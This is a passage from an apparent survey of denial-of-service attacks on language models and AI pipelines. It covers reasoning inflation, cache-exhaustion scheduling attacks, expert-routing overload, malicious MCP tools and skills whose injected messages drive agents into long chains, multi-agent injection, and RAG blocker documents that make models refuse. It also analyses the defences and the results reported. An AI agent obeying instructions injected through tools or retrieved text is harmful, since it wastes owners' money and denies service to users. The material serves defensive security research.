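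The best version of the attack made the ten models, which included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, produce an average of 18,759 tokens per prompt. The size of the increase depends on which ordinary requests are used for comparison. The output was 16 times the average for short factual questions, 4.4 times the average for a set of trick questions called SimpleBench, and 1.6 times the average for AIME problems. The paper's claim of six to seven times "benign queries" uses the average of the first two sets. Asking a language model that had not been trained for the attack to write hard puzzles led to 13,904 tokens per prompt, so the training added 35%.

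Liu and colleagues also report an "amplification ratio" of 286.7, which is easy to confuse with an amplification factor. The ratio divides the number of tokens the model writes by the number in the prompt, in this case 17,096 by 60, whereas an amplification factor compares the attack with an ordinary request. Ordinary AIME problems have a ratio of 96.6. The ratio can fall even when the attack gets stronger. The version that produced 18,759 tokens had a ratio of only 103.7 because its prompts averaged 181 tokens. Compared with AIME problems, the two versions have amplification factors of 1.4 and 1.6.

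A model can also spend a long time on a question that has no answer. In *Inducing Overthink*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) split mathematics problems into their statements and final questions, then mix, delete and swap the parts. Over five rounds, a genetic search (one that imitates breeding and selection) keeps the versions that lead to the longest and most hesitant reasoning. The search needs about 60 queries and no access to the model's internals. The team tested it on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Thinking, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared the results with those for the original problems and for problems with a necessary fact removed by hand.

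The paper's headline factor of 26.1 is the ratio of DeepSeek-R1's longest answer under attack on the MATH collection, 12,206 tokens, to its longest ordinary answer, 467. The averages, 8,817 and 355, give a similar factor of 25. But each run started from only ten problems, and elsewhere in the paper DeepSeek-R1 averages 1,259 tokens on ordinary MATH problems. With that baseline, the factor would be 7. The weakest result was on simple arithmetic, where Gemini 2.5 Flash's average answer became only 1.3 times as long. The attacker can also save money by running the search on a small open model. Arithmetic problems found this way still made the four targets' answers 2.3 to 8.1 times as long.

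*ExtendAttack* (2025) keeps the question's meaning but writes characters in it as number codes, which the model must decode before it can start answering. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, this made o3's responses more than 2.5 times as long.

These attacks are hard to rank because researchers tend to get poor results from their rivals' methods. Kumar and colleagues found that ReasoningBomb barely lengthened o1's reasoning, while Liu and colleagues measured an average of 7,928 tokens for OverThink, less than half of ReasoningBomb's total. OverThink still did better than ReasoningBomb on GPT-5 and MiniMax-M2 in Liu and colleagues' test. Each team used the other's attack in a setting it was not designed for.

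### How detectors performed

Kumar and colleagues tested OverThink against three guardrails, programs that screen text for attempts to manipulate a model. None flagged the attack. These tools look for forbidden content or signs of a jailbreak, and a calculation exercise contains neither.

Liu and colleagues combined a filter for unnatural text with a language model, GPT-4o, that judged whether each prompt was designed to provoke excessive reasoning. GPT-4o also read the first 2,000 tokens of each answer. Together these checks caught every prompt from Engorgio and AutoDoS, two of the older attacks, but only 1.6% of those from ReasoningBomb. That is barely above the 1.1% they flagged among ordinary problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition. A stronger judge might do better, but it would use more computation because it would have to read every request.

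Li and colleagues tried a check that needs less computation and stops answers containing too much repetition. The server still collapsed after a few dozen hostile prompts, because the long answers rambled without repeating themselves word for word. The check also slowed the service from the start.

An application can defend against OverThink by rewriting retrieved text before the model reads it. This worked better than Kumar and colleagues suggest when they call the defences they tested largely ineffective. Rewriting reduced reasoning under the general-purpose attack from 3,710 tokens to 250, below the 540 used without an attack, and left 820 under the version woven into the page. Another defence, asking GPT-4o to remove irrelevant material, worked only against the woven version. Rewriting may also damage information the user needs, but this test can't show how much. The undefended model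 answered 60% of questions correctly without the attack and 100% with it, which suggests that there were too few questions to measure accuracy.

### Why a reasoning limit is hard to set

A provider that cannot recognise hostile requests could limit reasoning for everyone, which would cap the cost of each request just as an output limit does. But limiting reasoning harms honest users more than limiting ordinary text. Someone whose essay is cut short still has most of it, whereas a user whose model reaches the limit while reasoning may get no answer and still have to pay for the tokens.

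The provider also has to choose the limit without knowing how hard the next honest question will be. These averages from Liu and colleagues, which include both reasoning and answer, show how little room there can be:

| Model | Short factual question | AIME problem | ReasoningBomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 21,538 |
| Nemotron-3 | 4,464 | 23,191 | 28,537 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
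| Claude 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |

For DeepSeek-R1, a token limit high enough for the average AIME problem would shorten the average attack response by less than a sixth. A hostile request could still use 23 times as many tokens as a short factual question. A limit would work better for GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, because the attack made them write much more than they did for AIME problems. But a limit set at their AIME average would still cut off their responses to the harder problems.

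OverThink is even harder to stop with a token limit. It made o1 use about 7,500 reasoning tokens, and seven of the ten models in Liu and colleagues' study used more than that on an average AIME problem. A limit high enough to let those models do competition mathematics would not interrupt an attack of that size.

A strict limit reduces the damage. Liu and colleagues simulated a server that handled one request at a time and replaced 10% of its short factual questions with hostile prompts. With a limit of about 32,000 tokens, the attack took up 64% of the computing time and halved the number of legitimate requests served. With a limit of 4,000, it took up 27%, and the server handled 28.5% fewer legitimate requests. The lower limit did little harm to legitimate users in this test because their questions needed few tokens. On a service where people ask difficult questions, it would cut off many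 answers.

Li and colleagues found that only a limit of 128 tokens kept their test server stable, and a limit that low would make a reasoning model useless. But their server was unusually weak. It ran on four old consumer graphics cards, and ten hostile prompts a minute slowed it considerably even with a limit of 256 tokens. At that limit, the prompts required at most 43 tokens a second, so ten ordinary prompts a minute with answers of the same length would presumably have overloaded it too.

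A provider could instead set a different limit for each request. Kumar and colleagues suggest estimating the necessary effort from the user's question alone, because an attacker may have altered the retrieved text. This could work well against OverThink, which attaches a hard problem to a simple question, but it would do little against ReasoningBomb, because the question itself is hard.

Such estimates are also not very precise. A defender could use the predictor that Liu and colleagues built for their attack, but it identified which of two new puzzles needed longer reasoning only 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That may be good enough to decide which request should wait, but it is a poor basis for cutting off a customer's answer.

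Li and colleagues had more success without any estimate. Their scheduler ran each request for 1,024 tokens and then sent it to the back of the queue. This kept the service running against a single attacker, although honest users with long problems waited longer. They warn that several attackers at once could still fill the queue and delay everyone else.

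## Attacks on servers shared by many users

A very long answer costs the provider money, but it may not delay other customers, depending on how the server divides its processors and memory among them.

### How a server runs out of memory

vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, keeps one list of running requests and another of waiting ones. When a running request finishes, the scheduler, the program that decides which request runs next, can admit another. An answer of 10,000 tokens holds its place in the batch for a long time, but short requests keep passing through the other places.

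Memory is harder to share. vLLM divides key-value cache memory into small, equal blocks and gives a request more blocks as its answer grows. The request normally keeps its blocks until it finishes, so a few long answers can use memory that could have served many short ones.

If the first waiting request won't fit in the free blocks, vLLM's scheduler by default admits none of the requests behind it, even smaller ones that would fit. Engineers call this head-of-line blocking. The rule stops small requests from overtaking a large one indefinitely, but it also means that someone with a one-line question may wait while the GPU has unused arithmetic capacity.

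Meanwhile the running requests keep growing. If they need more blocks than the server has, the scheduler interrupts the most recently admitted request and puts it at the front of the waiting list. Reloading that request's cache from the computer's main memory takes time proportional to its length. Recomputing the cache can take much longer, because for very long texts the work grows roughly with the square of the length. A few extra tokens can push a nearly full server over its limit and force it to recompute the cache for thousands.

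### Fill and Squeeze

*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes Fill and Squeeze, an attack designed around these rules. The attack first uses up the free cache memory, so that new requests cannot start. It then holds the server near its limit, so that the scheduler keeps interrupting and restarting requests that have already begun.

The team first tested whether long answers alone would delay other users. They ran LoopLLM, an attack that provokes long, repetitive text, against a server with a batch size of 16. Even when half to three-quarters of the requests were malicious, ordinary users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token. Later tokens took about 7% longer, because the GPU has to read all the stored tokens from memory at every step.

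The main comparison used vLLM with its default settings on an Nvidia L40S GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. Simulated users sent short instructions at random times, while the attacker could only send text and measure how long replies took. The table gives the simulated users' average wait for the first token, in seconds. Fill and Squeeze appears twice because it can occupy memory with different kinds of request.

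| Attack | Qwen3-8B | Gemma3-12B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Engorgio | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| LoopLLM | 1.80 | 3.46 | 1.07 |
| ExtendAttack | 0.85 | 10.55 | 13.29 |
| Fill and Squeeze, plain requests | 11.05 | 97.83 | 5.31 |
| Fill and Squeeze with ExtendAttack | 35.95 | 104.50 | 16.08 |

The paper's abstract reports a slowdown of 75 to 742 times compared with no attack. Those figures come from the plain-request version on Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B; the figure for the DeepSeek model is 68. The introduction gives an average slowdown of 20 to 280 times compared with existing attacks, which is hard to reconcile with the table. Compared with the strongest existing attack on each model, the better version of Fill and Squeeze made users wait about 20 times as long on Qwen3-8B, 10 times on Gemma3-12B and 1.2 times on the DeepSeek model.

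The results also complicate the paper's claim that attacks based on long output are largely ineffective against modern servers. ExtendAttack by itself raised the average wait on the DeepSeek model about 166-fold, more than Fill and Squeeze did with plain requests. The effect seems to depend on whether the long answers fill the memory. The scheduler interrupted requests 773 times during that ExtendAttack test. It interrupted none under Engorgio, which hardly changed the wait on any of the three models, even though it sent Qwen3-8B 4,613 requests, compared with 180 for Fill and Squeeze.

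Most of the delay seems to come from the blocked queue rather than the interruptions. When Wang and colleagues removed the second phase of the attack on Qwen3-8B, the number of interruptions rose from 268 to 854, but the average wait fell from 12.1 seconds to 3.6. Without the first phase, there were no interruptions and no delay.

The attack delayed some users far more than others. On Qwen3-8B, plain-request Fill and Squeeze produced an average wait of 11 seconds, but the slowest 1% of requests waited more than 400 seconds and accounted for over a third of all waiting time. At the prices Wang and colleagues assumed, each test run cost the attacker less than a dollar.

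The most effective attack can depend on the serving program. SGLang, another open-source program, reserves room for up to 4,096 future tokens when it admits a request, so requests that only might produce long answers can exhaust its budget. On SGLang, LoopLLM delayed Gemma3-12B's users by an average of 267 seconds, compared with 212 for Fill and Squeeze. ExtendAttack also did slightly better than Fill and Squeeze on the DeepSeek model.

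The attack failed completely against Llama-3.1-8B on vLLM. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the model's context limit of 8,192 tokens and its tendency to end answers early. Dividing a model among four GPUs instead of two also greatly reduced the delay, and with eight, an attack of the same strength no longer worked. But in a simulation based on real traffic records, the attack cost 40% less when the service was busy, because honest customers had already filled much of the cache memory.

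The attacker also has to judge how full the server's cache is. Tokens arrive more slowly as the cache fills, so the attacker can estimate this from the speed of the replies it receives. A program trained on these timings estimated memory use correctly 87% of the time in the laboratory and 68% of the time on a production service with two copies of a much larger model. The team did not attack the production service, so whether a large commercial service would suffer similar delays remains untested.

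A provider could remove most of the blocking by letting small requests overtake a large one, though requests running at the same time would still slow one another down. It could also limit how much cache each customer may hold. If the limit applies to each account, an attacker could get around it by opening several accounts, unless the provider can tell that they belong to the same customer.

### When one GPU gets most of the work

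An attacker can also slow a shared server without increasing the total work it does. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer contains several networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for every token. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. Providers often put the experts on different GPUs. Ordinary text spreads the work fairly evenly among them, but the model can't move on to the next layer until every GPU has finished its share.

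*RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that some unnatural texts make the router send nearly every token to the same experts. The GPUs that hold those experts are then overloaded while the others sit idle. Counting tokens would not reveal the problem, because the model processes no more of them than it would for an ordinary prompt of the same length.

The worst possible crowding, measured as the load on the busiest GPU divided by its fair share, is:

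imbalance = G × min(k, e) ÷ k

G is the number of GPUs, k is the number of experts the router chooses for each token, and e is the number of experts on each GPU. For Mixtral-8x7B on two GPUs, the result is 2, meaning that one GPU does all the expert work. On four GPUs, the result is 4. It is still 4 on eight GPUs, because each GPU then holds only one expert, so the two experts chosen for a token must be on different GPUs.

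The measured delays were smaller, partly because the router doesn't always choose experts on the same GPU and partly because some of the model's computation happens outside the experts. Huang and colleagues replaced half of the requests on an eight-GPU Mixtral-8x7B server with hostile ones. Ordinary users whose requests were batched with hostile ones waited 1.61 times as long for the first token. A batch of only hostile requests took 2.48 times as long, which would delay the people queuing behind it.

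Models with many experts were more resistant at the same scale. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. When half the requests were hostile, users waited 1.12 times as long on eight GPUs and 1.53 times as long on 32. Providers therefore face a tradeoff when adding GPUs. Dividing a model among more GPUs weakened Fill and Squeeze because it added cache memory, but placing experts on more GPUs makes this kind of crowding worse.

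The paper's figure of 3.06 for Mixtral-8x7B comes from a commercial service. The team sent it 100 hostile and 100 ordinary prompts, each 20,000 tokens long, at a low rate to avoid disrupting other customers. On average, the first token took 4.9 times as long to arrive for hostile prompts as for ordinary ones, and 3.06 is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. Both figures measure the attacker's own wait, so the 1.61-fold delay on the test server is better evidence of harm to other users.

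An outsider also cannot see why a commercial service is slow. For Kimi-Linear, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the lower bound on the slowdown was 4.73 times on the commercial service. On Huang and colleagues' 32-GPU system, batches containing only hostile requests took just 1.63 times as long. The commercial service may have used a more vulnerable arrangement of experts, or something other than crowding may explain part of the delay.

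Providers can place the most easily overloaded experts on separate GPUs. In a simulation, this reduced average crowding by 36.7% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on 16 GPUs. Separating the experts did not help models that use only one expert per token, because all hostile tokens still go to the same GPU.

### How a little more load causes a long wait

The effect of extra work on other users depends heavily on how busy the server already is. For a single server with random arrivals, queueing theory gives the average time from a request's arrival to its completion as:

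T = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of requests the server can complete per second when it is continuously busy, and λ is the average number that arrive. With a capacity of 100 requests a second, the formula gives:

| Arrivals per second | Average time | Time exceeded by the slowest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 ms | 92 ms |
| 80 | 50 ms | 230 ms |
| 95 | 200 ms | 921 ms |
| 99 | 1,000 ms | 4,605 ms |

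An increase from 80 to 95 requests a second adds only 19% more load but quadruples the average response time to 200 milliseconds. The server still takes an average of 10 milliseconds to process each request, so requests spend the other 190 milliseconds waiting in the queue.

The calculation assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate and that the server handles them one at a time in order of arrival. It also assumes that processing times follow an exponential distribution, with many short jobs and a few much longer ones. Finally, it assumes that the queue has no size limit, that no users give up waiting, and that the server has been running at this load long enough for the average to settle. A language-model server breaks several of these assumptions, most obviously by processing requests in batches, so the formula can't predict its exact delays. But the formula does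 show why the same attack may go unnoticed on a quiet server and cause long waits on a busy one.

### Sending more work to a shared model

The DeepSloth attack described earlier slowed requests by making a small device pass every input to a remote server. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied how a similar attack affects the server's other users. In its system, the device sends an image to a larger cloud model only when its own small model is uncertain, and the attacker creates that uncertainty.

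One experiment used an image classifier that takes 1.3 milliseconds on a small device and a larger one that takes 27.4 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU. The device keeps its own answer if its first choice is sufficiently more probable than its second, and otherwise sends the image to the larger classifier in the cloud. Changing pixel values by at most 8 levels out of 255 raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, so the same number of images placed 2.16 times the demand on the cloud model.

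That result required full access to the small model. An attacker who could see only whether an image went to the cloud raised the share to 88.5%, using at most 31 observations per image. An attacker who can choose the images doesn't need to alter them, because nearly half of ordinary images already go to the cloud and the attacker can submit only those. The team also tried twelve ways of cleaning images before classification. When the attacker took the cleaning into account, at least 99.8% of images still reached the cloud.

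To estimate the effect on other users, Gu and colleagues simulated a queue with the processing times they had measured. The system received 50 images a second, and the cloud model could process 36.5. Without an attack, about 23 images a second reached the cloud, or 63% of its capacity. When attackers supplied half the images, the number reaching the cloud rose by 59% to about 36.5 a second, which used all its capacity. When images arrived at random times, the slowest 1% of ordinary users' cloud requests were delayed by more than 166 milliseconds without the attack and more than 1,737 milliseconds with it.

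The delay stopped growing there because the simulated system had room for only 64 requests and rejected new ones when it was full. Processing 64 images at 27.4 milliseconds each takes about 1.75 seconds.

With other arrival patterns, the attack multiplied the delay by 2.26 to 12.8. This factor varied mainly because the normal delay did, while the delay under attack was always between 1.64 and 1.74 seconds. When all the devices sent their images in step, the slowest 1% already took 757 milliseconds without an attack, so the factor was smaller. When the initial load was 30 images a second instead of 50, the attack made the delay only 1.6 times as long.

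The simulation left out network delays and had a single cloud GPU that processed one image at a time, with no way to add capacity. The exact factors would differ on a real service, but any system in which a device's uncertainty determines how much work reaches a shared model could have the same weakness.

### The price of a global cap

Gu and colleagues also propose a defence, Bounded Escalation, which limits cloud work without trying to recognise altered images. It caps the number of requests each user can send to the cloud. It also reserves half of its 64 places for authenticated users, those who have proved their identity, and serves them first. If the system rejects a request, the device returns the answer it has already calculated.

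An attacker can evade the individual limits by posing as many users. In the test, 25 attackers used 250 identities, each sending too few cloud requests to exceed its limit. An optional global cap addresses this by limiting the total number of requests from all unauthenticated users. The delays below are the 99th percentile for accepted cloud requests from legitimate users.

| Defence | Delay for authenticated users | Delay for all legitimate users | Legitimate unauthenticated requests rejected |
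|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Priority for authenticated users only | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Bounded Escalation without the global cap | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| Bounded Escalation with the global cap | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

Adding the global cap reduced the delay for all legitimate users from 1.6 seconds to 85 milliseconds, but it also rejected more than half of the legitimate cloud requests from unauthenticated users. Attackers sent about 25 cloud requests a second and legitimate unauthenticated users sent about 6, while the cap admitted about 15 in total. The cap applied to both groups alike, so it rejected roughly half of the requests from each. Attackers still accounted for 59% of the work the cloud model did.

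The delay figures leave out rejected requests, so they make the cap look better than it was for the people it turned away. Those users still got quick but less accurate answers from the device. Gu and colleagues estimate that accuracy across all legitimate users fell from 89.7% without a defence to 85.5% with the cap. Raising the cap to 32 requests a second reduced rejections to about 3%, but the delay rose again to about 1.5 seconds.

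Authenticated users gained almost nothing from the cap because priority had already reduced their delay to 77 milliseconds. A service whose customers all log in could probably omit the cap if attackers cannot take over legitimate accounts. The study excludes such takeovers.

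## Agents and pipelines driven into long chains of work

An output limit applies to one answer at a time, but a single request to an agent can lead to dozens of answers. Each time the agent gets a result from a tool, such as a search engine or a database, it calls the model again to decide what to do next. An attacker who keeps this cycle going can make one ordinary task use far more computation than the output limit seems to allow.

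### Why later steps cost more

A language model starts each call afresh, so the program that runs the agent normally sends it the whole conversation again, including the results of earlier tool calls. Some providers store the conversation themselves, but they still charge for reading it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the total number of tokens the model reads over N calls as:

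total input = N × P + T × N(N − 1) ÷ 2

On each call, an agent's model rereads the starting prompt and all earlier tool results. With a starting prompt of 2,000 tokens and tool results averaging 1,000, the model reads 65,000 tokens over 10 calls and 860,000 over 40, so four times as many calls require about 13 times as much reading.

The bill usually grows more slowly than this, because providers often charge less for text they have recently processed and stored. Zhang and colleagues ran the same tasks with different ways of handling old tool results, and priced stored and new input separately. Keeping the results in full cost 21% to 36% more than deleting or summarising them. But on tasks that depended on earlier results, the agent succeeded in only 2 of 12 cases when they were deleted, compared with 10 or 11 when the program kept short summaries.

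### A tool that withholds its result

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, showed how a malicious tool can prolong a task that still ends correctly. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. The attacker runs one of these services and waits for an agent to use it. The attacker keeps the tool's functions and final result the same and changes only the descriptions and messages that the agent reads. These instruct the agent to include a long, pointless passage in each call, and the tool returns the real result only after several calls.

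The team tested six models on 261 single-tool tasks from ToolBench and 203 from BFCL. The table gives the average number of tokens a model wrote per task.

| Model | ToolBench, ordinary | ToolBench, attacked | Factor | BFCL, ordinary | BFCL, attacked | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 260 | 81,830 | 315 | 195 | 77,052 | 395 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 638 | 65,273 | 102 | 770 | 67,585 | 88 |
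| GLM-4.5-Air | 634 | 63,694 | 100 | 389 | 67,656 | 174 |
| Mistral Large | 127 | 61,354 | 483 | 87 | 57,255 | 658 |
| Llama-DeepSeek-70B | 197 | 65,546 | 333 | 157 | 68,464 | 436 |
| Seed-32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 | 950 | 90,298 | 95 |

The paper's headline factor of 658 comes from Mistral Large on BFCL, the only one of the twelve results below 60,000 tokens. The factor is the largest because the model wrote so little on ordinary BFCL tasks. Zhou and colleagues describe the 658 as an increase in cost per query, but it counts only the tokens the model wrote and leaves out the repeated reading.

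These totals were possible because the output limit of 16,384 tokens applied to each call separately. Zhou and colleagues treat six calls as their attack's budget, which allows up to 98,304 tokens. OverThink, which lengthens the reasoning within a single answer, never averaged more than about 13,000 tokens in the same experiment.

Most tasks still succeeded. With Llama-3.3-70B, 96.2% of the ToolBench tasks went through the long chain and ended in a correct answer, compared with the model's normal success rate of 98.1%. The gap was wider for other models, reaching 19 percentage points for Llama-DeepSeek-70B on BFCL. Some of that gap may not reflect failed tasks, because the attack figure does not count a task as a success if the agent completed it without following the long chain.

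An automated search refined the wording of the tool's messages, but a handwritten version already produced between 49% and 87% as many tokens as the refined one, so an attacker could do considerable damage without any optimisation. The search made a bigger difference to reliability than to token count. For Qwen-3-32B on ToolBench, it raised the share of tasks that followed the chain and succeeded from 51% to 80%.

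Monitoring rarely caught the attack. Two guard models that read the whole exchange flagged fewer than 3% of cases, as did the agent's own model when the researchers asked it to check its behaviour. The tool's procedure was tedious but contained nothing dangerous for the guard models to find. Limits on a whole task capped the cost, but the attack tended to use up the full allowance.

The attack also slowed other users of the same server. Zhou and colleagues ran 25 tasks at a time on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. The peak share of key-value cache memory in use, typically below 1% without the attack, rose to between 35% and 74%. If the 25 tasks shared the highest peak equally, each held about 3% of the memory, so about 34 such tasks would have filled it. An ordinary workload running alongside the attack lost about half its speed on average, even though the cache never filled.

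### Smaller factors in working agent software

Zhou and colleagues ran their tests in a simulator with prepared tool results. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried a closely related attack using commercial models and real billing. They attacked OpenClaw, an agent program that people extend with third-party "skills". A malicious skill multiplied the median number of tokens read by 2.7 to 16.4, depending on the model (Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6) and the strength of the attack.

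The two studies are not directly comparable, because one counts tokens written and the other counts tokens read. There are also good reasons to expect smaller factors in real software. OpenClaw adds the instructions for every enabled skill to every model call, so even a simple request uses many tokens, which raises the baseline the attack is measured against. Its agents can also run programs, and some wrote a short script to produce the text the skill demanded, which takes far fewer tokens than writing it out. For users of this kind of software, a factor of 2.7 to 16.4 is a more realistic guide than 658.

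Both attacks require the victim to use something the attacker controls, which is harder to arrange than sending a prompt. But an attacker could publish a skill that looks useful or compromise a component that a popular skill depends on. Dong and colleagues point out that agents can run skills on a schedule, with nobody watching. They turned scheduling off in their own experiments to limit their costs.

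### When one agent starts others

In a chain, the work of each step adds to the total. If an agent can start several others, and each of those can do the same, the number of calls can multiply at every level. When every call starts b more, over d levels, the total is:

calls = (b^d − 1) ÷ (b − 1)

If each call starts one more, ten levels produce 10 calls. If each starts two, ten levels produce 1,023 calls, and if each starts three, they produce 29,524. A limit of three new calls per agent would not prevent this growth. Gu and colleagues also point out in their survey that an attacker can stay within every local limit and still exhaust a shared resource. A system that recognises duplicate tasks or restricts the number of levels would stop much earlier than these totals suggest.

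Mobius Injection, an attack by Zi Liang and colleagues, uses a single piece of injected text to make agents call one another repeatedly. According to Gu and colleagues, it increased the number of calls at one node of a system by up to 51 times and, in tests with several nodes, increased 95th-percentile latency by up to 229 times. Neither figure accounts for the attacker's costs. CORBA, another attack in the survey, spreads an instruction from agent to agent until the whole group is busy exchanging meaningless messages.

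A safety filter that many agents share can also become the bottleneck if an attacker makes its checks slow enough.

### Sending work to the most expensive model

Systems without language models can branch too. A traffic camera may pass each picture to a detector, which sends every person it finds to a face-recognition model and every car to a licence-plate reader. *AESOP* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examined one such pipeline, in which reading a plate took about 32 times as much computation as recognising a face. The paper's attack makes small changes to the picture so that the detector reports hundreds of cars that aren't there, and the pipeline then runs the plate reader on each one.

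Across five pipelines, AESOP multiplied the number of calculations by 329 to 2,407. The increase was largest in a road-surveillance system. The strongest earlier attack, which targeted only the detector, multiplied that system's calculations by 117. An attacker without access to the detector's parameters can prepare the pictures on a similar model. This method multiplied the calculations by 3.6 to 58. The five pipelines mostly used untrained models, so these results are better evidence of how work spreads through a pipeline than of how a real camera system would perform.

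The increase in computation also did not always match the increase in delay. In a smart-home pipeline, AESOP multiplied the calculations by 870 but only doubled the response time, because a language model at the end accounted for most of the normal delay. Li and colleagues warn that an operator might notice a few seconds' delay while the computing bill grew several hundredfold. Such a large increase in the bill seems unlikely, because their count of 3.25 billion operations for an ordinary input is too low to include the language model. A model with 70 billion parameters, the size they hosted for these experiments, needs around 140 billion operations per token.

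For a more realistic test, the researchers built a traffic-monitoring pipeline from fully trained models and gave it ten altered pictures. They then added common ways of managing load, including processing license plates in batches, accepting only higher-confidence detections, and using short queues that discard new items when full.

| Setting | Pictures per second | Plates processed | Detections discarded |
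|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 0.578 | 6 | 0 |
| Attack, no defence | 0.006 | 9,315 | 0 |
| Attack, batches and higher confidence | 0.018 | 5,576 | 0 |
| Attack, batches and short queues | 0.354 | 304 | 9,011 (96.7%) |
| Attack, all three defences | 0.396 | 199 | 5,377 (96.4%) |

The pipeline almost stopped without short queues. Short queues let it recover more than half its normal speed, but it discarded about 96% of the detections. An operator watching only the speed could think the system had largely recovered.

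Li and colleagues conclude that such a camera would fail to record 96% of passing vehicles. The experiment doesn't show this, because clean pictures produced only six plate readings and nearly all the discarded detections were false ones that the attack created. The queue doesn't distinguish real cars from false ones, so it would probably lose many real ones too, but the researchers did not count them.

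Every picture in that test was hostile. When only one in a hundred was hostile, an undefended pipeline slowed from 0.66 to 0.32 pictures a second. Processing pictures in batches and raising the confidence threshold increased the rate to 0.69 without discarding anything from a queue. The choice between collapse and heavy data loss therefore applies to a sustained attack, and ordinary load management may be enough against an occasional hostile picture.

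### Denial of wallet

An attacker can also run up an agent owner's bill or use up their quota without slowing the service or taking it down. This is called a denial-of-wallet attack. Zhang and colleagues take the term from earlier work on serverless computing, a type of cloud service that charges for each use. Agents face the same risk because their owners often pay by the token and may never look at the intermediate steps.

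At $20 per million output tokens, a task with a 60,000-token chain costs $1.20, and 1,000 such tasks cost $1,200. At $50 per million, the price the OverThink team gives for Anthropic's Fable 5, the same 1,000 tasks would cost $3,000.

Costs rise further if each call rereads what the agent wrote in earlier calls. An agent that writes 10,000 tokens in each of six calls, then makes a seventh to give its answer, rereads 210,000 tokens in total. If input costs $4 per million tokens, a fifth of the output price, the rereading adds $0.84 per task and raises the total for 1,000 tasks from $1,200 to $2,040. A discount for stored text would reduce the extra charge.

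Zhang and colleagues estimated the cost of such attacks from the token counts and list prices of commercial providers. The median attacked session cost $0.72 and the most expensive $3.40. Nine ordinary sessions had a median cost of 1.4 cents, so the typical attacked session cost about 50 times as much. The paper also reports a factor of 14,293, which compares the model's total input during a session with its input in the first call. Any long session that began with a very short prompt would have a high factor, even without an attacker.

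The amount of text the agent read depended heavily on how soon it stopped. Llama-3.3-70B ended all nine sessions of the most direct attack within two turns. When the malicious tool returned short results at first and longer ones later, the model read about 17 times as much relative to its first prompt. A tool that behaves normally in a brief trial may therefore make an agent read a large amount of text in a long task.

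Security guidance has begun to treat cost as part of the same problem. OWASP, a software-security foundation, publishes a list of the main risks to language-model applications. Its entry *LLM04*, "Model Denial of Service", already mentioned high resource costs and included the example of a web page that causes an agent to make many more web requests. For the 2025 edition, OWASP broadened the title to "Unbounded Consumption", which also fits an attack that leaves the service running.

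A faulty agent can run up a bill without an attacker, for instance by repeatedly retrying a call that will never succeed. Such weaknesses appear to be common. Zhang and colleagues cite AgentDoS, an automated testing method that found 36 ways to exhaust resources in 16 of 20 open-source agents. They also scanned 3,830 public code repositories for MCP servers and related software, and found a visible safeguard against runaway use in only 71. The scan is weaker evidence because the program that runs the agent can enforce limits even if the tool server has none.

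A spending limit protects the customer's money, but the agent stops working when it reaches the limit. An attacker who exhausts the budget therefore denies the customer service, even if the provider's servers are idle. The limit can also interrupt legitimate work. In a test of 24 long tasks by Zhang and colleagues, an agent with a fixed budget of 10 cents per task completed 13, compared with 22 when it could get more budget by making verified progress.

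## Attacks that make a system refuse or stop

An attacker can deny service without making a model do extra work. The system may promptly refuse a request, or a robot may stand still with its processors nearly idle. Output limits and spending caps don't help, because the attack stays below them. For this reason, Gu and colleagues treat attacks that halt a machine separately from latency attacks and call them "denial of action".

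### Documents that block an answer

Many organisations connect a language model to a collection of documents, such as customer reviews or internal reports, so that it can answer questions about them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. An embedding model converts each document into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a user asks a question, the system converts it the same way, finds the few documents with the most similar lists and gives them to the language model along with the question.

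Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that one planted document, which they call a blocker document, can make a RAG system decline a question it would otherwise answer. The attacker might be a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI-generated summaries. He can add and edit one document, but he can't see or change the others and doesn't know which models the system uses. He can question the system and read its replies, and he knows the exact wording of the question he wants to block.

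Part of the blocker closely matches the question so that the system retrieves it, and the rest provokes the refusal. An automated search found this second part by changing the text piece by piece and keeping the changes that brought the reply closer to a refusal. The system retrieved more than 97% of the blockers for their own questions and none for any other question, so an operator testing with different questions would find nothing wrong. The model often replied that it lacked information or that an answer might be harmful, even though the other four retrieved documents were ordinary.

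The team tested six small open models on 100 questions from a collection of Wikipedia articles and 100 from a collection of web pages. They counted a question as blocked only if the system had answered it before the attack. The table averages their results over both collections, two embedding models and three kinds of refusal.

| Model | Average share blocked | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 65% | 58–72% |
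| Llama-3.1-8b | 58% | 44–73% |
| Llama-2-13b | 55% | 51–60% |
| Vicuna-7b | 46% | 41–54% |
| Vicuna-13b | 40% | 31–50% |
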